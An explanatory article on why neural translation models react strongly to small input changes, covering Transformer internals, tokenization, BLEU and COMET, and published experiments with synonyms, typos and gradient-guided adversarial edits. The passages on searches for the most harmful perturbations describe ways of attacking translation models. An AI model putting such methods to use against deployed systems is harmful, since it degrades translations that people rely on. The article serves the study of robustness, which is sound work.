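# Why neural machine translation is sensitive to small changes in its input

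## How a translation model processes a sentence

Neural machine translation uses an artificial neural network to translate text from one language into another. The network takes a sentence in the source language and assigns probabilities to possible sentences in the target language, and a search procedure then looks for a sentence with a high probability. The network learns from a parallel corpus, a large collection of sentences paired with human translations, rather than from hand-written grammar rules. In the mid-2010s this approach displaced older statistical systems, which assembled translations from many separately tuned components, and it now dominates the field.

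These networks can react strongly to small changes in the source sentence. *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation* (Cheng, Tu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the Chinese sentence *tamen bupa kunnan zuochu weiqi AI*, roughly "they not-afraid-of difficulties make Go AI" word for word. The English output was "They are not afraid of difficulties to make Go AI". Replacing *bupa* with its synonym *buwei* changed the output to "They are not afraid to make Go AI". The new translation omits *kunnan* (difficulties), even though that word was still in the source, and so describes people who are unafraid of building a program for the board game Go rather than unafraid of the difficulties.

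A perturbation is any small change to the source sentence. A perturbation that introduces an error, such as a typo, is a corruption. Replacing *bupa* with *buwei* is not a corruption, because it swaps one correct word for another. This makes the omission of "difficulties" from the translation harder to excuse.

Finding where the word could have been lost requires following the sentence through the network. The easiest design to follow is the Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Most later translation models are based on it.

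### Tokens and embeddings

A neural network computes with numbers, so the text must first be converted to numbers. A tokenizer cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted a compression algorithm, byte pair encoding, to build such vocabularies. The algorithm starts from single characters, merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a text into a new symbol, and repeats this a chosen number of times. As a result, frequent words become single tokens while rare words remain split into pieces. In the paper's toy example, the algorithm is trained on *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*, and then cuts the unseen word *lower* into *low* and *er*. The vocabulary of the original English–German Transformer held about 37,000 tokens.

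If the tokenizer leaves each word of the Go sentence whole, the sentence is seven tokens long, counting the full stop. The model looks up each token in a table called the embedding layer. This gives the token's embedding, a learned vector (a list of numbers) that represents it and has 512 entries in the basic Transformer. The model then adds a positional encoding, a second vector of the same length that depends only on the token's place in the sentence. Without it, the network would have no information about word order.

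The input to the next stage is therefore a grid of seven rows with 512 numbers each. Swapping *bupa* for *buwei* changes exactly one row and leaves the others, including the row for *kunnan*, unchanged.

### The encoder

The encoder, the part of the network that reads the source sentence, passes this grid through a stack of layers, six in the original design. Each layer turns the seven vectors into seven new ones, called hidden states, one for each position.

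Inside a layer, self-attention computes for each position a weighted mixture of vectors from every position in the sentence, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. The Transformer runs eight such mixtures, or heads, side by side in each layer. A feed-forward network then processes every position separately, by the formula

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

where $x$ is the vector at one position and the $W$s and $b$s are learned weights. The formula expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and compresses the result back to 512.

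Two further operations surround both of these sub-layers. A residual connection adds a sub-layer's input to its output, so the sub-layer adjusts the vector rather than replacing it. Layer normalisation then rescales the sum to a standard mean and spread. Together they give $\text{LayerNorm}(x + \text{Sublayer}(x))$. Some later models, such as *MobileNMT* (2023), normalise each sub-layer's input instead, which gives $x + \text{Sublayer}(\text{LayerNorm}(x))$. In these models the sum passes up the stack without rescaling, and so does any difference between the sums for two sentences.

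Self-attention is the only one of these operations that moves information between positions. The feed-forward network, the residual connection and the normalisation work on one position at a time. So if the hidden state for *kunnan* differs between the two versions of the Go sentence, the difference must have come through self-attention.

Translation models need this mixing to choose the right words. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) gives the example of the English phrase "the man". The French article may be *le*, *la*, *les* or *l'*, depending on the word that follows, so a model has to consider "man" to translate "the". In a network that processed each word independently, a change to one word would affect only the treatment of that word, but the network would translate badly.

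### The decoder

The decoder writes the translation one token at a time. The model's probability for a whole translation is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} P(y_n \mid y_{<n},\, x)$$

where $x$ is the source sentence, $y$ is a translation of $N$ tokens, $y_n$ is its $n$-th token, and $y_{<n}$ is the target prefix, meaning the tokens before the $n$-th. The formula is the chain rule of probability and involves no approximation. It splits one very large question (which sentence?) into a series of smaller ones (which token next, given the source and everything written so far?).

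To compute one of these factors, the decoder passes the target prefix through its own six layers. These resemble the encoder's layers, except that a mask in the self-attention prevents each position from drawing on later ones, and each layer has an additional sub-layer called cross-attention. Cross-attention computes a weighted mixture of the encoder's final hidden states, with weights that depend on the decoder's current hidden state. The decoder receives information about the Chinese sentence only through cross-attention. After the last layer, a linear transformation gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The model adds the chosen token to the prefix and repeats the procedure until it produces a special end-of-sentence token.

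Both English versions of the Go sentence begin "They are not afraid", but the next word is "of" in one and "to" in the other. From that point on, the decoder works with a different prefix as well as a different source sentence.

Translation systems cannot score every possible sentence, so they have usually used beam search, which keeps a small number of the most probable partial translations, extends each by one token, and again keeps only the most probable. The number kept is called the beam size, which was 10 by default in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues. The resulting translation has a high probability, but not necessarily the highest.

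Training adjusts the embeddings, the encoder and the decoder together. The standard objective is to minimise the sum of $-\log P(y \mid x)$ over all sentence pairs in the corpus, which means making the human translations as probable as possible. Each term in the sum depends on only one pair, so no term compares the model's behaviour on the *bupa* sentence with its behaviour on the *buwei* sentence. Any consistency between the two has to come from the training data and the design of the network.

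### BLEU and COMET

An experiment on thousands of sentences needs an automatic score. One such score, BLEU, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference, normally a human translation of the same sentence. For each sequence length from one to four words, the usual version computes the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the translation is shorter than the reference. Scores run from 0 to 100.

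For the Go sentence, BLEU can be calculated by treating the first English output as the reference and the second as the translation, and ignoring the full stop. All eight single words of the second output occur in the first, as do six of its seven two-word sequences, four of its six three-word sequences and two of its five four-word sequences. The geometric mean of these four proportions is 0.69, and the brevity penalty multiplies it by 0.78, giving a BLEU score of about 54. Because the reference is the model's own earlier output, the score measures how much the wording changed, not whether either version was good.

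BLEU also does not distinguish a change of wording from a change of meaning. "They do not fear difficulties in making Go AI" preserves the sense of the first output, but the two share no sequence of three words, so by the same calculation this paraphrase scores 0. Researchers avoid such zeros by computing BLEU over whole test sets, but the score still does not separate the two kinds of change.

COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations to predict the rating a new translation would receive (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020, *COMET*). Its input is the source sentence, the translation and the reference, so in principle it can score a good paraphrase highly. When the input has been perturbed, Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, give COMET the clean sentence instead of the corrupted one that the model translated,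 so a translation scores highly only if it fits what the writer meant.

*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports that COMET has consistently agreed with human judges more closely than BLEU has. *Hy-MT3*, by Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026), reproduces newer results from the 2026 evaluation at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which show only a small advantage for COMET. On a combined measure of agreement with human judgements, the 2022 version of COMET reached 0.736 and a BLEU variant that works on subword tokens reached 0.725. COMET was better than the BLEU variant at scoring individual passages but worse at ranking whole systems. The best large language models acting as judges reached about 0.83. Much of the research on sensitivity to perturbations is older than these judges and reports BLEU or COMET. A large fall in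 either score is therefore informative, but a difference of about a point between two models should not carry much weight.

### Recurrent networks, Transformers and language models

The system that Cheng and colleagues tested was not a Transformer. Their baseline was a recurrent network, the older design, with two layers in the encoder and two in the decoder. A recurrent encoder reads the sentence in order and computes each hidden state from the current token and the hidden state before it:

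$$h_t = f(x_t,\, h_{t-1})$$

Information about *bupa* therefore reaches *kunnan* after one step and the final "AI" after four. Early recurrent translators compressed the whole sentence into a single vector of fixed length and translated long sentences poorly. Bahdanau and colleagues instead kept one vector per word. They ran one recurrent network from left to right and another from right to left, joined the two hidden states at each word, and had the decoder compute a new weighted sum of these joined states for every word it produced. The Transformer kept a form of this weighted sum, called cross-attention, and replaced recurrence with self-attention. Self-attention connects any two positions within one layer, while a recurrent network needs one step for each word from one position to the other.

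The recurrent and Transformer designs are both encoder–decoder models, and most of the research on sensitivity concerns one or the other. A change in the input spreads differently through each, so a mechanism found in a recurrent network may be weaker or absent in a Transformer.

Machine translation has since moved mostly to large language models. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of that year's 36 submissions used them and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. Recent large language models are often decoder-only, and Peters and Martins describe the source sentence as part of the decoder's context. The prompt contains an instruction and the source sentence, and the model continues the text with a translation. A decoder-only model has no separate encoder or cross-attention, because a single stack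 of masked self-attention layers processes both the source and the target prefix.

The mask affects which hidden states a substitution can change. Replacing *bupa* can change the hidden state at the earlier word *tamen* in an encoder, but not in a decoder-only model. In both designs, it can change the hidden states at *kunnan* and every later position, as well as any part of the translation.

The factorisation still holds for language models, since they too write one token at a time, but some systems now search for a translation in a more elaborate way. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a language model produce a pool of candidate translations for each passage, then had language models compare the candidates in pairs and vote for a winner. In such a system, a small change to the input can alter the pool of candidates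 as well as the choice among them.

In all these designs, replacing *bupa* with *buwei* at first changes only one row of numbers, but it can change the English translation and cause a word to go missing elsewhere in the sentence.

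## How much one changed word alters the translation

Researchers tend to publish striking examples, like the Go sentence. To find out how common such cases are, several groups edited whole test sets and compared the translations before and after. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2020 and used recurrent networks or early Transformers. Peters and Martins showed that newer systems are far less sensitive to many kinds of noise, so the figures describe the older models.

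### Synonyms and random words

Cheng and colleagues replaced one word in each sentence of a test set with a synonym. After this change, their recurrent network gave a different translation for 69.74% of the sentences. BLEU between the old and new translations was 79.01, where 100 would mean that nothing had changed.

The English sentences in the training corpus average about 27 words. If 70% of the translations changed and the rest did not, a score of 79 corresponds to roughly three scattered words in each changed translation, or to a single run of six. Swapping in a synonym justifies changing at most one word or short phrase of the translation, so the average change was somewhat larger than necessary, though most of each translation stayed the same.

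Some sentences fared much worse than the average. One example in the same paper is a headline about new rules for electronic banking. With *zhongguo* (China), the translation was "china's electronic bank rules to be implemented on march 1". Replacing that word with *zhongfang* (the Chinese side) changed it to "china to implement new regulations on business management", which leaves out both the banks and the date.

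Cruder edits also lowered BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human translations. The ordinary model, not trained for robustness, scored 41.38 on the unedited sentences. Replacing one random word with another lowered this to 37.21, and replacing five lowered it to 21.03. Deleting five words gave 28.65, and swapping five words with their right-hand neighbours gave 32.96.

Much of the fall in BLEU after random replacements is legitimate, because a faithful translation of a source with a wrong word also contains a wrong word. In a 27-word translation, one wrong word at a random position lowers BLEU by about 9% on its own, and five lower it by about 41%. The measured falls were 10% for one replacement and 49% for five. These scores are therefore only weak evidence that the damage spreads to other words, and the synonym test is better evidence.

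The smaller loss after swaps may not mean that the models translated the reordered sentences correctly. *Sometimes We Want Translationese* (2021) found that translation models were fairly robust to changes in source word order, and suggested that the models may be hallucinating a translation of the original sentence. If the new order changes the meaning, that translation is wrong.

Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, ran a similar test on a Transformer. They replaced 5% of the words, roughly one per sentence, with words that had similar embeddings. They made 100 edited versions of each sentence and kept the one that a language model rated most natural. BLEU against the human translations fell from 44.59 to 41.54, a loss of 7%. BLEU against the model's translations of the unedited sentences was 77.08, 23% below a perfect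 match. If all the new wording had been wrong, the two scores would have fallen by about the same proportion, so most of it was about as close to the human translation as the wording it replaced.

In a Chinese sentence about friendship between China and Russia, replacing one word for "close" with another made the Transformer write "the two countries" instead of naming them. Cheng (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation*, gives a German example, in which a committee's spokesman announces that he will go to court if the summoned (*geladenen*) witnesses still refuse to testify. When the synonym *vorgeladenen* was used instead, the English translation left out the spokesman and had the committee announce that "he will be brought to justice". Cheng counts the translation of the original sentence as correct, but it also said that the spokesman would be "brought to court" rather than go there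 himself.

### Edits that keep the sentence correct

Fadaee and Monz (2020), in *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models*, looked for edits that leave the sentence grammatical and give only one part of the translation a reason to change. They started from German–English sentence pairs in the WMT test sets of 2013 to 2018 and generated 10,000 variations in four ways:

- They deleted a common adverb, such as "now", from a list of 50.
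- They raised a number by one to five, for example from 30 years to 31.
- They inserted a common word where the two words on either side made it likely.
- They changed the gender of a person, for example from "He" to "She".

They edited the reference translations to match. They left out negation because negating a sentence can legitimately change the structure of its translation. A few variations were implausible, such as a date of "October 34th", but a translator can translate an impossible date as easily as a possible one.

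Their opening example adds or removes the German word *sehr* (very) in a sentence that means "I am relieved and very humble". The Transformer produced these translations:

| German source | English output |
|---|---|
| Ich bin erleichtert und sehr bescheiden. (original) | I am relieved and very modest. |
| Ich bin erleichtert und bescheiden. | I am easier and modest. |
| Ich bin sehr erleichtert und bescheiden. | I am very much easier and modest. |
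| Ich bin sehr erleichtert und sehr bescheiden. | I am very easy and very modest. |

The model translated *erleichtert* (relieved) correctly only in the original sentence. The edit in the second row is two words away from *erleichtert*, and making the modesty less emphatic should not change relief to ease.

Fadaee and Monz measured such changes across all the variations with two numbers. The edit distance is the fewest tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one translation into the other. The span is the distance between the first and last positions that differ. Ideally, these edits to the input produce an edit distance of at most two and a span of zero. They called a change major if both numbers exceeded ten, and found major changes in 18% of the recurrent network's translations and 13% of the Transformer's.

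A major change in the translation can still be harmless. Changing the book title "97 Orchard" to "101 Orchard" in the input also led the model to replace "the US" with "the United States" and "talks about" with "writes", but the annotators saw no difference in quality. By contrast, changing the number of elderly passengers from 43 to 45 in a report of a coach accident turned "a coach with 43 senior citizens as passengers" into "a 45-year-old coach as a passenger" in the translation.

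Annotators examined 400 randomly chosen cases. They judged 71% of the recurrent network's changes and 68% of the Transformer's to be expected results of the edit. The unexpected changes were mostly paraphrases and dropped words, with some differences in word order and verb tense. The annotators then ranked the paired translations for quality, using the source and reference. Quality differed in 26% of the recurrent network's cases and 19% of the Transformer's.

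Trivial edits to correct sentences affected translation quality in roughly one case in five or more, though in some of those cases the original sentence may have had the worse translation. The difference between the two designs is less certain, because a gap of seven points could be chance if the 400 cases were divided evenly between the models.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation*, reported similar figures for English to Chinese. They created 4,692 edited sentences, each by replacing one noun, adjective or number with a similar word. In a sample of 400, they found only three unsuitable edits. When comparing translations, they tried to exclude the part that came from the replaced word, so that only changes elsewhere would count.

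How often they found such changes depended on how strictly they counted. Some difference remained in 44% of cases for Google Translate and 47% for a Transformer. When they counted only pairs of translations that shared less than 80% of their text in the same order, the shares fell to 7% and 14%. Two of the researchers also read 298 pairs and judged 36% of Google's and 47% of the Transformer's to be inconsistent. They counted any difference in meaning or tone and any new spelling of a name, so these are not rates of serious errors, but some of the differences do matter. For example, Google Translate rendered "Men do good research in computer science" with a phrase meaning "very good" research, but when the subject was "Women", the phrase meant "a lot of" research.

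### Typos and scrambled letters

Typos damage a translation more than replacing words with other correctly spelled ones. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested recurrent models on transcripts of TED talks. One model, built with the Nematus toolkit, used subword tokens and scored 34.22 BLEU from German to English on unaltered text. Its score fell to 3.39 when they swapped two inner letters in every word of four letters or more, to 0.61 when they replaced one letter in every word with one from a neighbouring key, and to 0.29 when they scrambled all the letters of every word.

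They also collected real spelling mistakes from Wikipedia revisions and texts by language learners, and misspelled every word for which they had found a mistake. The same model then scored 10.68. A model that worked entirely on characters instead of subword tokens also fell, from 29.97 to 5.68 with the letter swaps and to 12.68 with the real mistakes.

These tests used a lot of noise. The real mistakes affected about 40% of the German test words, or seven to eight in an average sentence, and the synthetic edits affected nearly all of them. Many words are also hard for people to read when all their letters are scrambled (*iones* for *noise*). But a German speaker had no trouble translating an unfamiliar passage with scrambled inner letters, while the character-based model and Nematus both failed on it.

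Spell-checking helped only in part. The real mistakes lowered Google Translate's score for German from 38.7 to 18.6. Accepting the first suggestion of Google's spell-checker for every detected error raised it to 25.0. For Czech, the same procedure lowered the score slightly, from 12.3 to 11.2.

Changing a single letter in the input can change the meaning of a translation. Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, give a Finnish sentence that their model translated as "It certainly seems very likely." After they changed *tuntuu* (seems) to *tumtuu*, the model produced "It will probably darken quite probably."

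### Relative loss and consistency

BLEU on noisy text mixes two things, how good a model is and how much the noise affects it. Niu and colleagues proposed two measures to separate them. Let $y$ be the human reference, $y'$ the translation of the original sentence, and $y'_\delta$ the translation of the perturbed one. With BLEU as the quality score, the first measure is

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{\text{BLEU}(y'_\delta,\, y)}{\text{BLEU}(y',\, y)}$$

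and the relative quality loss is one minus this ratio. In their example, one model falls from 40 to 38 and another stays at 37. The first loses 5% and the second loses nothing, so the first is more sensitive, although it is still the better choice for noisy text.

The second measure, consistency, compares the two translations with each other and needs no reference. BLEU gives a different result depending on which text serves as the reference, so they calculate it both ways and take the harmonic mean:

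$$\text{consistency} = \frac{2ab}{a+b}, \qquad a = \text{BLEU}(y'_\delta,\, y'), \quad b = \text{BLEU}(y',\, y'_\delta)$$

For the two translations of the Go sentence, $a$ is about 54 and $b$ about 53, which gives a consistency of 53.

They applied both measures to Transformers in eight translation directions, after misspelling each word with a probability of 10%. With an ordinary byte pair encoding tokenizer, the relative loss ranged from 13% (Finnish to English) to 26% (English to German). Consistency ranged from 52 to 73. Within each language pair, the correlation between the two measures was between 0.91 and 0.98, so low consistency is a good indicator of lower quality for this kind of noise.

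A changed translation is a weaker sign of lost quality when words are substituted than when they are misspelled. When Cheng, Jiang and Macherey replaced 10% of the words with similar ones, BLEU between the Transformer's old and new outputs was 62, about the same as the 61 that Niu and colleagues found for misspelled English–German text. But the relative loss in quality was 13%, half the loss from misspelling. The comparison is loose because the languages differ, but it fits the idea that substitutions cause more harmless rewording than typos do.

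Relative loss also allows a rough comparison across the experiments:

| Edit | Model | BLEU before and after | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of words replaced with similar ones | Transformer, Chinese–English | 44.59 → 41.54 | 7% |
| One random word replaced | Recurrent, Chinese–English | 41.38 → 37.21 | 10% |
| Two random words replaced | Recurrent, Chinese–English | 41.38 → 31.40 | 24% |
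| 10% of words misspelled | Transformer, English–German | 39.70 → 29.38 | 26% |
| 40% of words with real spelling mistakes | Recurrent, German–English | 34.22 → 10.68 | 69% |
| Two letters swapped in every longer word | Recurrent, German–English | 34.22 → 3.39 | 90% |

Chinese sentences in the training corpus of Cheng and colleagues average 22 words, so replacing two words changes about 9% of them. The resulting loss in translation quality is close to that from misspelling 10% of the words in English–German, the worst of the eight directions. A misspelled word in that direction therefore reduced quality about as much as an unrelated word did, although a reader could usually have worked out what the misspelled word was.

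### Average cases and worst cases

All these experiments used edits chosen without the model's internal calculations, so they estimate the average effect. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, searched instead for the most harmful edits. They used the model's gradients to estimate how much each possible edit would increase the model's error, then approximated the worst case by choosing the edit with the largest estimate. One such search changed the German word *Psychotherapeut* to *Psy6hothearpeiut*, and the English translation changed from "therapist" to "psychopath".

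A search for the edits that most damage a translation easily finds ones that change the meaning of the source, and the model is not at fault for those. For example, an unrestricted search by Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) turned the French for "Why do this?" into something like "building do this?", which has no good translation. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, they therefore counted a perturbation as successful only if it destroyed more of the meaning in the translation than in the source. They estimated both losses with chrF, a score from 0 to 100 based on shared character sequences.

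Each search allowed up to three substitutions per sentence. For a subword Transformer translating French to English, the unrestricted search lowered translation quality by 25%, but the edited sources scored only 73 for similarity to the originals. A search restricted to swapping letters within words lowered quality by 18%, with a source similarity of 88. A search restricted to words with nearby embeddings lowered quality by 19%, with a source similarity of 77. Only the letter swaps consistently met the study's requirement. By this test, much of the apparent damage from the worst word substitutions came from changes to the meaning of the source.

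Random edits can also change a sentence's meaning. *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that random noise lowered a recurrent model's BLEU from 25.35 to 16.70, but human judges gave the noisy sentences only 2.32 for preserving the meaning. Sentences produced by the paper's own method, which searches for edits that harm the translation, scored above 3.7.

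The gap between average and worst cases also depends on how many words change. When Ebrahimi and colleagues altered one letter in every German word, their model scored 6.87 BLEU with random changes and 4.50 with changes chosen by a search for the most harmful ones. When they swapped adjacent letters instead, random swaps did slightly more damage than those the search chose. The search had a much clearer advantage when the aim was to remove or replace one particular word in the translation and leave the rest unchanged.

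Such errors can also occur without anyone searching for them. In 2017 Facebook's system mistook an Arabic word for another that differed by one character and translated "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest.

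## How the changed word enters through the tokenizer and the embedding layer

A translation model computes with token embeddings rather than letters, so an edit to the source sentence reaches the network only after the tokenizer and the embedding layer have converted it. This conversion can turn an edit that a reader barely notices into a large change in the network's input.

If the new word has its own token, only one vector in the input grid changes, as when *buwei* replaces *bupa*. The same happens when a typo produces another word, such as "form" for "from". Some common misspellings also have their own tokens. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) note that a tokenizer built from web text with many examples of "teh" is likely to include it.

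Most typos, however, produce a string that is missing from the vocabulary, and the tokenizer has to assemble it from smaller tokens.

### How a typo breaks a word

In *BPE-Dropout*, Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019) show how byte pair encoding builds the word *unrelated*. The tokenizer starts from the nine letters and applies its merges in a fixed order, producing *re*, *at*, *ed*, *un*, *ated*, *rel*, *related* and finally *unrelated*. Each merge works only if its two parts are adjacent. If a writer types *unrelatde*, the tokenizer cannot form *ed*, so it cannot form *ated*, *related* or *unrelated*. With these eight merges alone, it produces five tokens instead of one: *un*, *rel*, *at*, *d* and *e*. A real tokenizer has thousands of merges and would probably join some of these pieces.

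Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, give an example from large language models, in which a stray letter turns "young" into "youneg":

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| a young swan | a / young / swan |
| a youneg swan | a / you / neg / swan |
| a young swan, split on purpose | a / y / oung / swan |

The typo replaces the embedding of "young" with those of "you" and "neg", and nothing in these two embeddings indicates that they came from "young". The token "you" is presumably the ordinary pronoun, whose embedding the model learned from sentences addressed to someone.

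The typo also moves "swan" from third position to fourth. In the original Transformer, this changes the word's positional encoding and therefore its vector, even though the word itself is the same. The vectors of any later words would change too. This shift is probably the smaller problem, because the later words keep their distances from one another, and Vaswani and colleagues chose their encoding hoping that the model would learn to use relative distances.

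The extra token also makes the disturbance harder to measure. After a substitution, subtracting one input grid from the other leaves zeros in every row but one. After this typo, the grids have three and four rows, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Tsuji and colleagues therefore also split the correct word in two (last row of the table), which let them separate the effect of the wrong letter from that of the extra token.

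A fragment can suggest the wrong meaning. In the Finnish example from Niu and colleagues, misspelling *tuntuu* (seems) as *tumtuu* introduced the idea of darkening into the translation. The Finnish for "to darken" is *tummua*, so a shared token such as *tum* would explain the error. Missing spaces cause similar problems. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of the Turkish phrase *gün sayısı* (day count). Without the space, the tokenizer of Meta's language model Llama 3.2 splits it into *gü*, *ns*, *ay* and *ısı*, where *ns* combines the end of one word with the beginning of the next.

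### How many tokens a typo adds

Peters and Martins used the tokenizers of four systems to count the tokens per word in clean text and in text with keyboard typos, which replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key. The OPUS models are small Transformers, each trained on a single language pair. NLLB is an encoder–decoder model with 3.3 billion parameters and covers 202 languages. Tower is a language model with seven billion parameters, adapted for translation, and GPT-3.5 is an older model from OpenAI.

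| Tokens per word, clean → with typos | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.25 → 2.71 | 1.40 → 2.20 | 1.42 → 2.47 | 1.24 → 2.23 |
| Portuguese | 1.29 → 2.62 | 1.53 → 2.21 | 1.88 → 2.55 | 1.71 → 2.34 |
| Korean | 1.75 → 2.93 | 2.03 → 3.02 | 6.37 → 7.44 | 4.17 → 5.12 |

At these rates, an English sentence of 27 words would grow from about 34 tokens to 73 with the OPUS tokenizer, and from about 38 to 59 with NLLB's. Even deleting letters, which shortens the text, makes the token sequence longer.

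For Korean, Peters and Martins also measured how many of the original tokens survive. They put a typo into every word and computed the F1 score between the old and new token sequences, a measure of overlap on which identical sequences score 100:

| Typo in every Korean word | OPUS | NLLB | GPT-3.5 | Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keystrokes swapped | 21.6 | 27.6 | 39.5 | 50.0 |
| One keystroke deleted | 27.3 | 35.1 | 52.3 | 62.4 |
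| One neighbouring key pressed instead | 33.8 | 42.3 | 62.8 | 71.9 |
| One keystroke doubled | 36.9 | 45.7 | 65.5 | 74.8 |

Tower preserves the most of a misspelled Korean word's original tokens because its tokenizer handles Korean inefficiently. It splits even a correctly spelled word into more than six tokens, and a typo changes only some of them. Peters and Martins did not find the same pattern in the other languages.

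More overlap between the token sequences of the original and altered input did not guarantee a better translation. With two keystrokes swapped in every word, Korean-to-English translation lost an estimated 26 COMET points for Tower and 23 for NLLB, although Tower's token sequences changed far less. OPUS had the least overlap and lost the most, an estimated 50 points, but the OPUS models also differ from the others in size and training.

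### Whether the splitting itself does harm

A typo both changes a word's spelling and causes the tokenizer to split the word, and either could harm the translation. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that language models generally do better on inputs in which every word is a single token. This is weak evidence that splitting causes the harm, because split words, such as "ostriches", also tend to be rare, and inputs with rare words may be harder for other reasons.

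*Broken Tokens?* (2025) separates the effect of splitting words from the effect of misspelling them. Its experiments left the text unchanged but made the tokenizer skip merges at random, with probabilities from 10% to 90%, so that correctly spelled words reached a language model in more, smaller pieces. Performance generally fell as the number of tokens rose, so splitting does some harm by itself, at least in language models.

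According to Provilkov and colleagues, standard byte pair encoding segments a given word the same way every time and splits only rare words into pieces. The string *ated* occurs in many English words, but the tokenizer usually includes it in a longer token, so training seldom updates the embedding of *ated*. The researchers found that the most frequent strings in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens rarely appeared as separate tokens. A typo can therefore turn a familiar word into pieces that the model has rarely had to translate.

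Training on more text of the same kind may not fix this sensitivity. Provilkov and colleagues misspelled 10% of the words in an English–French test set. Models trained on four million and 16 million sentence pairs each lost 3.1 BLEU.

Altıntaş and colleagues tested how much depends on the tokenizer by training 14 language models with the same architecture, mix of training data and starting point, but different tokenizers. They then gave the models simple multiple-choice questions with various perturbations. One model reads bytes, the units in which computers store text, so it has no word-sized tokens to break, and a typo changes only a few bytes.

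This model had only a small advantage on typos, spacing errors and similar noise. Its accuracy fell by 18% in languages other than English and by 14% in English, compared with averages of 21% and 15% across all 14 models. Its advantage was larger on English spelling and grammar mistakes, where it lost 4% and the average model lost 11%. The average number of tokens per word did not explain the differences between tokenizers. The most robust of the 14 tokenizers, TokenMonster, has a fairly small vocabulary learned from English alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it does well because it represents a word more consistently. Many tokenizers, for example, have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front.

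Belinkov and Bisk tested a character-based translation model, which had no subword tokens. Swapping two letters in a word changed only the order of the characters in its input, but the model still lost 81% of its BLEU score, while their subword model lost 90%. Splitting misspelled words into subwords seems to make typos more harmful, but a model can fail badly without it.

### The distance between two embeddings

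Replacing one single-token word with another doesn't split anything into subwords, but it can still change the network's input substantially. Michel and colleagues contrast text with images, in which one can alter every pixel by an amount too small to notice. An embedding table has only one row for each token, so the smallest possible change is to the nearest other row.

An illustration with round numbers gives a sense of the scale. Suppose that every embedding has length 1. The distance between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ then depends only on their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

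$$\|a - b\| = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(a, b)}$$

If embeddings have length 1, two unrelated words with a cosine of 0 are 1.41 apart, and two near-synonyms with a cosine of 0.8 are 0.63 apart. Both distances are large compared with the random noise that Cheng and colleagues added to embeddings in one of their training methods. For example, Gaussian noise of this kind with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 512 entries moves a vector by about $0.01 \times \sqrt{512} \approx 0.23$. Replacing a word with a near-synonym moves it almost three times as far, and replacing it with an unrelated word moves it about six times as far. These figures are illustrative, since real embeddings differ in length and the similarity of synonyms varies from pair to pair.

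Words that are close together in the embedding table also don't reliably have similar meanings. The standard training objective does not explicitly draw the embeddings of synonyms together. When Michel and colleagues restricted their search for harmful edits to each word's ten nearest neighbours, the candidates for the French *pourquoi* (why) included *interrogez* (interrogate), and those for *aussi*, which meant "this" in "this fast", included *plsu*, a misspelling of *plus* (more).

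*TransFool* (2023) presents a search that measures similarity with a language model's embeddings instead of the translation model's. Its edits preserved meaning better in almost all cases. The edited sentences scored above 0.83 for similarity to the originals but could still severely reduce translation quality.

### Why rare words are worse placed

A rare word's token seldom appears in training sentences, so its embedding has had fewer chances to reach a useful position. In *FRAGE*, Gong, He and colleagues (2018) examined the embeddings of a Transformer trained for English–German translation, counting the most frequent 20% of the vocabulary as common and the rest as rare. Common words had sensible nearest neighbours, but more than 90% of the nearest neighbours of rare words were other rare words, usually with unrelated meanings. Over 30% of the rare words were other parts of speech of common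 words, so many should have had better neighbours.

Gong and colleagues explain the pattern with word2vec, an older method for learning embeddings. All the vectors started close to the origin. During training, the vectors of common words moved about twice as far as those of rare words, which stayed near the origin.

The embedding of a rare word piece may not be close to those of related words. In an English–French Transformer with ordinary byte pair encoding, Provilkov and colleagues found that the closest neighbours of the rare piece *withdra* included "molecules", "aromatic" and "publishers", but not "withdraw".

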